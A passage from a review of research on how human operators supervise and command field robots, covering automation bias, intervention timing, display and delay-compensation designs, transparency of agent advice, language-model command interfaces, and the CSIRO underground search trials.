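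Failures seemed to do much more harm when software went from analysing the situation to choosing what to do. Among the experiments that included this change, the average tau for recovery was −0.90. This fits the advice of Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo to automate decisions only moderately, but the support is weaker than the average makes it seem, because only two of the six experiments measured recovery, and both came from the same laboratory in Berlin.

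### The nuclear operators

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that only four of the 18 experiments had tested anyone other than students. Those four tested military personnel, air traffic controllers and airline pilots, and showed no consistent effect of automation. More automation improved routine performance for the pilots, worsened it in one of the two military experiments and made no difference in the other two studies. The objection is fair, but only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured recovery from a failure, and its finding of no effect is weak evidence that automation doesn't impair recovery among professionals.

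Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. In a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant, licensed crews followed test procedures for the pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Workload and performance after a failure did not change measurably.

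Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant did not close, while the software that guided the crew through the procedure kept working. Good software may well help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself goes wrong or disappears. Field robots can have both kinds of failure. A rover with a jammed wheel and accurate diagnostics is like the plant with the stuck valve. Bainbridge was worried about the other kind, such as a robot whose map puts a ditch in the wrong place.

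The two sides also measured awareness differently. The crews had to judge how important various plant readings were at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They add that eight crews in each test order may have been too few to reveal a difference, that nobody measured routine performance, and that the crews did report more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased.

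These objections weaken the plant experiment as a refutation, but they don't show that the trade-off affects professionals, which Wickens and colleagues accept is an open question. The crews also had years of training on their plant, which could protect them in a way that a student's few hours of practice cannot. Operators of field robots vary widely in their experience with their machines. A rover planner may work with one machine for years, while a firefighter may drive the brigade's robot a few times a year and so be closer to the students.

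### Accepting a wrong answer

Software can also make errors while it keeps running. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of checking other available information. It leads to errors of omission, such as missing a survivor the software did not mark, and errors of commission, such as sending a crew to a pile of rags that the software marked as a survivor.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system to study how people check an automated aid and take over from it. The aid diagnosed faults in the system, and some versions also proposed or carried out the repair. Participants could check each diagnosis against the system's readings, and the experimenters recorded which readings they opened. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants followed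 it after checking too little. Others followed it after opening the readings that contradicted it, which they either explained away or did not take in. This bias toward the aid appeared with every version, but only the most automated version made it harder for participants to return to manual work.

When an operator confirms a search robot's detections, a log showing that he opened the photograph is poor evidence that he checked it. Experience with the diagnostic aid helped, but a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

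### When to step in

In most of these experiments, the automation fails and the person has to respond. A field robot's operator usually has to decide first whether the robot has failed, since one that has stopped in a tunnel may be stuck or about to find its way out.

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied that decision at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*. Their simulator ran the navigation software and operator screen that CSIRO had used with real robots in a tunnel competition. They recruited 27 people and afterwards grouped them by self-reported background into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced users. The intermediates knew something about robotics or AI but were new to this simulator.

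Each participant watched recordings of a tracked robot exploring four tunnel systems, so everyone saw it make the same mistakes. In the third mission, it passed up an unexplored tunnel and went back along one it had already covered. In one of the other missions it jammed in a narrow passage, in another it got stuck at a dead end, and in another it struggled with a slope and then stopped near an obstacle. Participants could intervene once per mission by placing a waypoint, which ended the mission on their screen. The researchers later continued the simulation from each waypoint to see how much ground the robot would have covered.

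The researchers timed each intervention against the moment when the robot had been stuck for 10 seconds at the planned point of failure. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, and their timing varied less. They reacted to plain signs such as a halt or a nearby wall. The other two groups waited until closer to the failure because they knew that such robots sometimes free themselves. One intermediate user described a rule of waiting 10 to 20 seconds. Even experienced users could step in too early, and one thought afterwards that the robot would have corrected itself "if I had been more patient".

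Most people placed the waypoint near the robot, whatever their experience. Experienced users placed their waypoints more consistently and pointed the robot away from the trouble. Novices and intermediates often set the wrong heading, which sent the robot on detours, and in the first mission they directed it into the narrow tunnel where it was going to get stuck.

The robot covered significantly more ground after an intervention by an experienced or intermediate user than it did alone, but not after one by a novice. In the third mission, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had worked well until near the end, when it took a wrong turn that only a few people noticed and corrected. People who have been told to watch for trouble, and who can set only one waypoint, will probably use it even when the robot is doing fine.

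Confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices gave 7.0 out of 10, experienced users 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. A team leader who picked the most confident volunteer to supervise a robot could easily pick someone whose help had no value.

All but two of the participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most preferred the robot to start the exchange. Jiang and colleagues saw this preference most strongly among novices and suggest prompting novices more and interrupting experts less. However, they found no significant effect of expertise on the preference, so their suggestion is a reasonable guess. Requests also work only if the robot detects that it is in trouble, and a robot that confidently turns back into an explored tunnel would not ask for help.

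Five experienced users are too few to say much about experts in general, especially since some of their skill was familiarity with this particular robot. The results may also be less certain than they look, because the analysis seems to treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them and one person's interventions tend to be similar. Expertise accounted for about 10% of the variation in timing after the researchers controlled for the mission, so much of the variation depended on other things.

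The limit of one intervention also affects how to interpret the main finding. An operator who can place another waypoint loses little by trying something early and correcting it, so waiting until the problem is clear is more useful when there is only one chance. Participants also never saw what their waypoint did, so the novices could not learn from it. The experiment supports teaching new operators how long their robot usually takes to recover. It does not show that waiting is generally better, and on a loose slope, 10 seconds might be too long to wait.

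### Who may change the autonomy level

The tunnel operators could only add a waypoint. With variable autonomy, someone or something also has to decide when to change how the robot is driven. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin tested this in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), using a simulated robot and a real one in settings modelled on disaster response. The operator could steer with a joystick or let the robot drive itself to waypoints. Only the operator could switch between the two in the human-initiative version, while the mixed-initiative version also let software switch.

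The software compared the robot's progress towards its goal with the progress an expert would make, and switched modes if the gap grew too large. To create such gaps, the experimenters added noise to the robot's sensors, which hampered the self-driving mode, and gave the operator a second task, which hampered their steering.

Operators who could switch modes drove better than those restricted to one mode, such as teleoperation, probably because the modes failed at different times and operators could switch to one that still worked. In the simulation, letting the software switch modes too further improved performance in driving and the second task, and reduced workload. The software detects when the robot has slowed to a crawl, which an operator busy with another task may not notice.

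The trial with the real robot exposed a conflict for control, in which the operator and the software could each undo the other's choice of mode. The software also lacked the context to interpret slow progress. An operator may be slow because he is distracted, or because he is looking at something or edging past a cable. A switcher that relies on speed alone cannot distinguish these cases, and it may take control from an operator who is being careful.

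In these experiments, the software and the operator could both decide when to switch, so the results don't show how a robot would perform if it alone decided. The tunnel participants' preference suggests a milder design, in which the robot proposes a switch and the operator accepts it. That would keep the two from competing for control, but it would lose some of the benefit when the operator is too busy to answer.

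### When the person makes things worse

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, compared three fixed ways of sharing work on a two-armed robot that installs brackets on a building's outer wall. The robot is stationary at a workbench, but the comparison is useful because the team tested the automation in both good and bad conditions.

Ten novices operated the robot through a virtual-reality headset. Under teleoperation, they moved the arms throughout. Under shared control, they chose the target, brought the drill near it and withdrew it, while the robot did the precise alignment and the drilling. The robot also ran without an operator, following fixed rules. Each arrangement had 100 trials per task.

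In good conditions, the robot performed best alone, succeeding in 96% of drilling trials, against 82% under shared control and 53% under teleoperation. Teleoperation succeeded in only 4% of trials at placing a bracket and 3% at fastening a screw, tasks that required the operator to turn an arm around to reach the far side of a plate. The operators had 20 minutes to get used to the headset and three practice attempts at each task, so the figures are weak evidence of how skilled operators would perform. On the drilling task, shared control cut the operators' average workload rating from 61.7 to 32.9 on a 100-point scale.

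The team then disturbed the drilling by changing the light, hiding part of the target or moving objects through the workspace.

| Drilling condition | Shared control succeeded | Robot alone succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 82% | 96% |
| A quarter of the target hidden | 81% | 91% |
| Dim light | 80% | 75% |
| Half of the target hidden | 77% | 56% |
| Other objects moving nearby | 74% | 42% |
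| Three-quarters of the target hidden | 73% | 33% |

The robot alone got much worse as the disturbance grew, while shared control hardly changed, since the operator could reinterpret the scene, correct the aim or try again. On a real site, the better choice depends on how often such disturbances occur. If a fraction *p* of the holes have three-quarters of the target hidden and the rest are undisturbed, the robot alone succeeds in 96 − 63*p* per cent of trials and shared control in 82 − 9*p* per cent. The robot alone therefore succeeds more often than shared control with a novice when *p* is below 14/54, or about 26%. Letting the robot drill alone and calling a person only for the obscured targets would succeed more often than either, provided that the robot can tell which targets are obscured.

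The results also depend on which steps the person does. In a separate series of trials, Chen and colleagues moved the steps of the drilling task from robot to operator one at a time. When the operator did three of the five steps, including the fine alignment, and the robot handled the withdrawal, success was 72% and the holes were 12.2 degrees off perpendicular on average. In the main comparison, people also did three steps but left the alignment to the robot, and the holes were only 2.2 degrees off. Operators in the main comparison had more freedom to recover from errors, which may explain part of the difference. A contract that specifies only "60% human control" would allow either arrangement.

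### What the laboratory leaves out

Simulated failures happen far more often than real ones. All four tunnel missions contained one, and the participants knew that their job was to step in, whereas a supply vehicle might follow its track for weeks between failures. If a dangerous fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, there is only about a 6% chance that it will occur during an experiment with 30 people working two hours each. Researchers therefore stage the fault, but they can surprise each participant only once, because after the first failure people watch for the next. Experiments that average over many failures probably make operators look readier to step in than they would be after a month without one.

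Most sessions are also too short to tire operators the way a night shift at a collapsed building would. Chen and colleagues gave their operators breaks of at least two minutes between blocks of trials and did not measure long-term fatigue. They designed the robot for work high on a building but tested it in a laboratory, where there was no risk of dropping a drill on someone below and commands were delayed by only 45 milliseconds.

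It is hard to predict how danger would change the results. The tunnel novices might have stepped in even sooner if the robot had been real and expensive, or they might have been afraid to intervene. A wrong waypoint had no consequences for them, but in a rescue it could strand the only robot on site, and leaving a stuck robot alone could delay help for a trapped person.

Laboratory experiments can also underestimate how well operators perform in the field. Experimenters often make automation fail at random so that the results do not depend on the timing, which leaves participants with no warning signs to learn. Real robots tend to fail for reasons that operators can learn, such as wet leaves, glass doors or low sun in the camera. An operator who has worked with one robot for a season may start watching closely as it approaches a glass door, well before any alarm.

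## Experiments on displays and commands

An operator can prepare for a glass door only if the screen shows how far away it is and whether the robot is turning towards it, and a camera picture often shows neither. Experimenters have compared ways of showing operators the robot's surroundings and plans, and ways of giving it commands. Most of these experiments have used simulators, inexperienced drivers or level floors.

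### What a camera view leaves out

A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a sixth of the robot's surroundings, so the driver has to remember obstacles outside the picture, such as a table leg beside the left track. Size is also hard to judge on the screen, where a 20-centimetre stone one metre away looks as big as a one-metre boulder five metres away. A slope can look level because the camera tilts with the robot. A driver who has turned the camera to the left may also forget that the robot is still driving straight ahead.

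A map in a second window restores some of this information, but the driver then has to match the two views. If the robot is heading west and the map has north at the top, a doorway on the left of the video is below the robot on the map.

Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, tried to remove that step. They drew the map as a virtual floor with raised obstacles and placed a model of the robot on it, seen from above and behind. The live video appeared in front of the model on a panel that turned with the camera. They compared this combined display with one that showed the video and map in separate windows.

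| Task | Time, separate windows | Time, combined display | Reduction in collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a set route, simulated | 249 s | 212 s | 87% |
| Follow a set route, real robot | 553 s | 270 s | 93% |
| Explore and map a room, simulated | 272 s | 178 s | 66% |
| Search side corridors with a movable camera, simulated | 250 s | 157 s | 91% |

Only eight people drove the real robot. In the mapping task, 17 of the 30 people with separate windows got the robot hopelessly stuck against a wall, compared with 9 of the 30 with the combined display. The times exclude these people and so probably understate the difference between the displays.

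Another experiment gave drivers video alone, a map alone or both, either in separate windows or in one combined display. In a simulated maze, people drove faster with the map alone than with the map and video in separate windows, apparently because the video distracted them from the map. In real corridors, people were slowest with the map alone, and adding the map to the video in a separate window made them no faster than video alone. The simulated map was perfect, while the real robot had to build its map from sensor readings, which may explain the difference. The combined display of map and video did best in the corridors and was among the best in the maze.

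The benefit was smaller in an experiment where people had to find and identify as many things as they could. In a simulated cave, they identified 21.1 places in six minutes with the combined display and 18.1 with separate windows. With a real robot, the combined display did not help them find more objects or finish sooner. Many novices also struggled to drive while moving the camera with a joystick, and Nielsen and colleagues remarked that the experiment sometimes seemed to measure thumb dexterity. Letting operators turn the camera by moving their heads may help, since this lowered workload in *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026).

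Nielsen's robots all drove on flat floors, and the designers chose the height of the virtual obstacles, so a kerb and a wall could look alike. A display drawn from the robot's map also reproduces the map's mistakes. In the outdoor trials reported in *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), a ground robot failed to recognise a kerb, and the map from its companion drone marked some buildings as roads. The video is worth keeping on the screen partly because it lets the operator catch such errors.

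### Steering with a delay

Nielsen and colleagues also had 18 volunteers drive a simulated robot with delays of zero, half a second and one second. The combined display cut their times by 27%, 26% and 19% respectively, and their collisions by 84%, 65% and 27%. Driving with the combined display and an extra half-second of delay took about as long as driving with separate windows and no extra delay.

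Delay affects steering more than speed control, according to experiments cited in *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022). A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further, then have to steer back when the vehicle turns too far. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), the delay between a steering command and the vehicle's response reached 750 milliseconds, partly because of the steering mechanism itself. The engineers judged the system safe below 20 kilometres an hour; at that speed, the vehicle travels about four metres during the delay. They based this judgement on roughly 250 seconds of recorded driving, not on a measured accident rate.

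A predictive display shows the driver the likely effect of a command before the real picture arrives. The software starts from the vehicle's last reported position and heading, then uses a model of how the vehicle moves to add the effects of commands not yet reflected in that report. It draws the vehicle at the predicted position, for example as an outline ahead of the old viewpoint. When the driver turns the wheel, the outline turns at once. Each new report resets the starting point, so prediction errors build up only over the length of the delay.

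For a vehicle driving straight ahead, the predicted position is the last position plus speed multiplied by delay. Suppose the model uses a speed of 1 metre a second, but the wheels are slipping and the vehicle moves at only 0.8. A half-second delay then puts the outline 10 centimetres too far forward, and a six-second delay puts it 1.2 metres too far forward, which is enough to place it on the wrong side of a ditch.

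The predicted-trajectory paper cites a study of 57 people in which even a simple predictive display improved performance by 20%. *Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (2021) describes a simulation with a half-second round-trip delay, in which a vehicle with a predictive display followed almost the same path as one with no delay. Even without the display, the vehicle avoided every obstacle because its onboard controller corrected the driver's outdated commands. *A Delay Compensation Framework Based on Eye-Movement for Teleoperated Ground Vehicles* (2023) reports that using the driver's eye movements to predict the intended path improved handling and reduced mental effort when the delay exceeded 200 milliseconds.

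*SRPT vs Smith Predictor for Vehicle Teleoperation* (2023) explains that slippery ground and crosswinds make the prediction worse because the model doesn't account for them. These are also conditions in which the driver most needs an accurate picture. A model of the vehicle also can't predict that someone has just stepped into the road. Researchers are now testing whether AI video models can generate the missing view, as in *Towards Generative Predictive Display for Vision-Based Teleoperation* (2026). An outline is obviously a guess, but a generated road could look as real as a filmed one, so the screen should mark which parts are predicted.

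### Showing the plan and the reasons for it

Once a robot chooses its own actions, the operator also needs to know what it is trying to do. In *Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools*, Bruemmer, Gertman and colleagues describe an experiment on this at Idaho National Laboratory. Some operators understood the robot's behaviour and did much better than they had with plain teleoperation. Others were confused when the robot took the initiative, fought it for control and did worse than before.

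In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a model of what such a machine should show. They based it on the three parts of situation awareness, which are noticing what is there, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Bhaskara (2017) describes the model's three levels in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. At level 1, the machine shows its goal, state and proposed action, so a supply vehicle might display that it is switching to the northern track. Level 2 adds the reasons, such as the ford on the usual track being too deep. Level 3 adds the expected outcome and its uncertainty, such as a likely arrival at 14:20 unless fog slows the vehicle. Chen's team thought an operator in a hurry might need only the action and the expected outcome, but Bhaskara found that nobody had tested this.

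*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the effect of adding reasons and uncertainty to a recommended plan. Participants directed a simulated team of unmanned vehicles while a software agent recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. Bhaskara's review gives the results, from which the figures for the plan alone can be calculated by subtraction.

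| What the agent showed | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plan alone | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Participants who saw only the plan were right in what works out at about 68% of missions, barely better than the 63% they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. The rate was about 80% when they also saw reasons, and 86% when they saw uncertainty as well. Workload and response time did not rise.

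In later experiments, explaining automated advice more fully has improved people's acceptance of correct advice more consistently than their rejection of wrong advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each, with advice that was right 75% of the time. With a fuller explanation, the students accepted about 91% of the correct advice, up from 86%, and decided about a second faster. Their rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports better acceptance of correct advice and no overall change in rejection of wrong advice.

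The kind of error may explain the difference. Mercado's participants received messages containing facts that the agent had not taken into account, so a list of its reasons could show them what was missing. Tatasciore's students had to spot a missing symbol or a wrong number in a chart. A detailed chart can make even unchecked advice look well founded, and the students did become more inclined to agree.

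Tatasciore and colleagues also tried labelling each recommendation as "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label showed lower confidence, students rejected more of both the wrong and the correct advice, so the labels brought no net gain. Mercado's agent displayed specific sources of uncertainty, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. This is probably more useful than a general confidence rating, because the operator can see what to check.

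More detail doesn't always help. In a convoy experiment that Bhaskara reviews, participants wrongly accepted suggested detours less often when they were given the reason, but adding the age of the underlying report cancelled the benefit. They may not have known how to interpret the report's age.

### Steering, waypoints, plays and speech

People may prefer a command method that leaves less to the robot. *Exploring Mixed Reality for Engagement in Robotics* (2026) compared a joystick, waypoints and drawing the robot's whole path by hand. Nine of the ten participants ranked the joystick best for performance and path-drawing worst. Drawing a path also took more mental effort than setting waypoints, probably because the person has to specify every bend, including many the robot could have worked out itself.

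A joystick is much less appealing when there is more than one robot. *HORUS* (2025) tested a mixed-reality interface, which adds virtual controls to the operator's view of the room, for managing two robots searching a corridor. People finished significantly faster with it than with teleoperation alone. However, it required more training than the roughly seven minutes needed for teleoperation alone, which matters more to a volunteer brigade than to a full-time crew.

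A play is a plan that the team agrees on beforehand and the operator calls by name, as in American football. For a supply vehicle, "back out" might mean stopping, reversing to the last junction, taking the other track and reporting the change. The operator can fill in a detail such as the speed limit and leave the rest as planned. This takes less time than placing five waypoints, and an operator who has practised the play knows what the vehicle will do next. When no play covers the situation, the operator has to return to waypoints or steering.

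*An Overview of Humans and Autonomy for Military Environments* (Barnes, Chen and colleagues, 2013) includes an experiment that tested a similar division of work. Four simulated robots had to trap a moving vehicle. They succeeded 96% of the time when operators chose their end points and software worked out the rest, and 86% of the time when the software did everything. The difference was not statistically significant, so the result only weakly supports leaving some details to the operator.

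The same review covers the US Army's experiments with spoken commands at Fort Benning. Speaking was faster than using hand controls for choosing items from a menu, and it helped soldiers do two tasks at once, such as moving the robot's arm by voice while driving by hand. But speech worked badly for aiming the arm or manoeuvring to take a photograph. These tasks need continuous small corrections, whereas a spoken command is a single step, which is better suited to calling a play.

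### Instructions to a language model

Operators must remember the right words for fixed voice commands, but a large language model (AI software trained on text) can turn an ordinary sentence into a plan. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), such a system cut non-experts' planning time from 101 to 48 seconds and raised the average quality score of the plans from 7.9 to 9.0. The system also checked the robots' progress against rules in formal logic, which can express requirements such as "do not enter the tunnel until the drone has searched it". The robots can pass this check even if the rule is not what the operator meant.

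The software around a language model matters a great deal. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) compared ways of commanding simulated rescue drones. Missions succeeded 87% of the time when people coded them by hand and 94% of the time with the full language system, which took 64% less time. A language model without the system's rescue knowledge and structured reasoning succeeded only 11% of the time. The time saving would probably be smaller if the system were compared with tapping on a map, because writing code is a slow way to command a drone.

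Small technical choices can have effects that an operator would not expect. In *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (2026), one small model scored 87.3% when it could answer freely and 19.1% when the software requested a fixed format. A larger model did slightly better with the fixed format. All 18 simulated missions selected for the final comparison succeeded, but in one group, two of the five original runs had failed and were replaced with successful reruns.

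Longer instructions cause more errors. One planner in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) handled every single-step instruction correctly but only 66% of those with several steps. The paper's own system handled 43% of the multi-step instructions correctly, partly because it asks for clarification or refuses when it detects a risk. That score is poor, but a wrong plan could lead to the loss of the robot, while an unnecessary question usually takes only a few seconds to answer.

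The interface in *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) shows the operator how it has interpreted each command and waits for confirmation. It is meant to ask for clarification when a command is unclear, but its prompt also instructs the model to make reasonable guesses if the user is vague. The operator therefore has to catch bad guesses at the confirmation screen, and the research on wrong advice suggests that people will miss some.

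Explanations from a language model can be wrong too. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers questions about a rover's planned route, such as what would change if it started 12 hours later. The chatbot's task success rate was 47% with GPT-5.4 and 53% with Opus 4.8. Newer models may do better, but at these rates a planner would have to check every answer.

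A chat window also divides the operator's attention. In the simulated rescue task of *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026), people with a language-model helper saved more victims per step, but no more in total. They spent less time looking at the scene and more at the chat. Separate windows cause the same problem, but it may be worse with text because reading a sentence takes longer than glancing at a map.

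No experiment here shows that typing a sentence works better than calling a practised play or setting a waypoint. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) reports that drones given a one-sentence mission found the incident in 95.7% of 255 simulated runs, but it leaves the comparison with manual waypoints to future work. A sensible compromise would be to let the model choose only from tested plays, then show the operator the chosen play and its details before any robot moves.

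### Which design advice has support

The 13 guidelines that Barnes and colleagues drew from the Army's research cover displays, commands, autonomy and the people who use it. Direct comparisons support their advice to use speech for menus and hand controls for turning, and to let operators override the robot's decisions rather than require them to approve each one first. In a simulation with pedestrians in the robot's path, operators who could override made better safety decisions overall than those who had to give approval. The operators who had to give approval often second-guessed the software when it was right.

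Their advice on alarms is more conditional. Operators coped better with an assistant that raised false alarms than with one that missed problems. They could check an alarm quickly on the map, but when the assistant missed problems, they had to keep watching the map and neglected their other task. The guideline therefore applies only when false alarms are few and easy to check. A search operator who needs a minute to examine each photograph may cope better with an assistant that misses some problems.

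The evidence for more immersive equipment is weaker. A 3D display combined with a controller that let operators feel what the robot's arm touched looked promising for bomb disposal in a test with nine people. The display made them significantly faster, but the controller had no significant effect on speed. Soldiers liked a head-controlled camera, but it brought no measurable benefit on an easy task. It helped on a harder task after the researchers added directional sound.

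Another guideline requires that operators have the final decision and that software agents signal their intentions clearly. The experiments did not test these requirements separately, but the Idaho and transparency experiments support the second. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) adds a little evidence for it from eye tracking. Twelve novices watched recordings of two robots at work, each filmed by three cameras. Their attention was steady when they could tell what a robot was trying to do and drifted when they could not.

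People watching the same scenario tended to look at similar actions, but their habits varied enough that one screen layout may not suit everyone. Participants also had to talk to the robots while watching, which may have changed where they looked, and the study did not compare displays. Wattearachchi (2025), in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*, likewise built ten principles into one tablet interface without testing it against another. Its 31 users brought at least one robot closer to the target in 98% of tasks, but it is unclear how much each principle contributed.

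The most useful finding from the eye tracking is that operators looked over from one robot to the other less often when the other was idle than the time spent idling would predict. They looked over more often than predicted when the other robot was doing precise work with its gripper. One participant reported being bored when a robot got stuck and becoming interested again only when it seemed to find something. A stuck robot is often the one that needs help, so a screen for several robots should clearly flag when one has stopped instead of relying on the operator to notice that the picture isn't moving.

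## Field trials and robot competitions

One of the two operators in the Brisbane trial told Robinson and colleagues that he got no alert when a robot's motor failed. He could find out only when he checked on that robot and saw that it had not moved. Field trials reveal such problems because machines and radios actually fail and the operator has other robots to look after. But a team can do only a few runs, and its operators are usually the engineers who built the system, so one stuck robot or one skilled driver can decide the result.

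### Searching underground

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the Subterranean Challenge (SubT), a competition in which teams sent robots into unfamiliar tunnels and underground buildings to find hidden objects. Only one person per team could direct the robots once they had gone in. A team scored a point when its operator correctly identified an object and reported its position to within five metres. In the final, in September 2021, DARPA hid 40 objects and accepted only 45 reports from each team, which limited guessing. CSIRO's team tied for the top score and came second on the tie-break.

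*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a fleet of robots designed to be fully autonomous. At the fleet's first competition, held in a tunnel, the human supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported the wrong object or location. The team later added a joystick and a way to set goal points by hand.

CSIRO's team had given its operator these controls and wanted to know how much they helped. DARPA had cancelled the cave round because of COVID-19, so the team held its own in natural caves at Chillagoe in Queensland. Robinson and colleagues reviewed the logs of four one-hour runs there. Each run scored four points, for a total of 16 out of a possible 44. Robots detected 14 of the objects found, and the operator identified the other two by inspecting the map. Operators steered by hand for less than nine minutes in four hours, mainly to send robots into new areas. Robinson and colleagues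 credit this steering with two extra finds.

The operators had done so little that the robots might have managed alone. The team could not tell from the logs, because an operator had directed every run, so it set up a comparison.

### Twelve missions in Brisbane

The comparison took three days. Each day the team laid out a different course with fencing, barriers and barrels, and hid 16 objects in it. Most missions used two tracked robots and one Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, and one pair of missions used a second Spot. Each operator had completed about 100 earlier runs. He first directed the robots for 30 minutes, then watched them search the same course by themselves.

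| Pair of missions | Objects found with an operator directing | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first pair | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second pair (four robots) | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first pair | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second pair | 14 | 14, or 16 with late finds |
| Course 3, first pair | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second pair | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79, or 81 with late finds |

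The published total for robots alone is 81, but the mission tables add up to 79 without the two late finds. A robot detected one of these objects 29 minutes and 29 seconds into the mission, within the time limit, but the operator didn't look at the picture until more than a minute later, after time had run out. A robot detected the other after the limit. Counting the late finds changes the size of the gap but not which side came out ahead.

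Robots with an operator also covered about 11% more ground and drove 9.5 kilometres, compared with 8.3 for robots without one. Safety events were too rare to compare. Robinson and colleagues count two emergency stops with an operator directing and three without. One of the stops with an operator was a precaution when a robot tried to climb a steep ramp, and one of those counted without an operator was a fall in which nobody pressed the button.

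### Where the extra finds came from

A single pair of missions accounts for most of the difference. On the second course, the robots found 14 objects with an operator and seven without. Excluding that pair, they found 76 of 80 objects with an operator and 72 without, or 76 and 74 if late finds are included. Counting only finds made in time, three of the six pairs were ties, and the robots found more with an operator in the other three. If the operator's direction made no difference, the robots would still do better with an operator in all three untied pairs one time in eight.

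In the bad mission, the robots found seven objects in half an hour, six of them in the first twelve and a half minutes. The team had added an obstacle that left a narrow gap. According to an operator, one robot got through a gap of this kind, past a chair, but its software then failed to generate a task on the far side. He thought that steering it briefly or giving it a couple of waypoints would have got it going again. A safety observer also had to stop one of the robots after it caught some temporary fencing. In the other unassisted mission on the same course, the robots found 14 objects in time.

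Six pairs are far too few to give a reliable average when results vary this much. Discarding the bad pair as a fluke would also be wrong, because getting a robot past an unexpected blockage is one of the main reasons to have an operator. The trial is consistent with operator direction usually adding little and occasionally adding a great deal. If so, its value at another site depends on how often the robots there get stuck, which cannot be determined from three courses in Brisbane.

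An operator confirmed the finds in every mission. In unassisted missions, the operator could only accept or reject a robot's report, but in assisted missions he could also correct the reported location. One operator said that at least one of his points depended on such a correction. Part of the gap between assisted and unassisted missions may therefore come from better reports rather than from where the robots went.

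The directed mission always came first. By the second mission the operator had seen the course and many of the objects, which probably helped him recognise true detections. Worn equipment or flat batteries might have reduced performance in the second mission, and the two effects cannot be separated without varying the order. The team also placed the radio relays in advance, because the robots could not decide where to drop them. In the real competition the operator had to do this, so placing the relays in advance biased the comparison in favour of the robots that worked alone.

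Both operators were experts, and less experienced people might have helped less. In the 2026 simulator study of tunnel robots, interventions by novices did not significantly increase the ground covered.

### What directing the robots cost

The operators rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they directed the robots than when they watched. They did not rate their own performance significantly better, and they were slower to deal with what the robots found.

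| Average time | With an operator directing | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Detection to the operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Review to the scored report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

In the first mission, a robot detected the mannequin representing a survivor after 43 seconds. The operator looked at the detection ten minutes later and had reported it by 13 minutes 50 seconds. When the robots searched the same course alone, they took over four minutes to detect the mannequin, but it was reported in under eight minutes. This was the largest gap. In the three other pairs with recorded times, the two reports came within about a minute and a half of each other. Nobody had told the operators to report quickly, and having seen the course before must have sped up the second round. Still, a rescue team would want to know about a survivor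 at once, and could have a second person check the photographs.

Robinson and colleagues report in one place that the operators steered by hand for 7.6% of mission time, and in another that they did so for 1.25%. The average steering time they give, two minutes and three seconds, is 6.8% of a half-hour mission, which matches neither figure. By any of these figures, steering took little time, but it required the operator's full attention. "As soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else," one operator said. If two robots had needed steering at once, he would have had to abandon one.

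Some of the reasons operators gave for stepping in were about themselves rather than the robot. One mentioned panic as time ran out. Another said he was in a worse mood than the day before and had wanted to intervene more. Operators also had sound reasons to intervene. Steering was faster than waiting for the software to plan, and an operator could see that a whole branch of the course remained unexplored while the robots were busy with corners.

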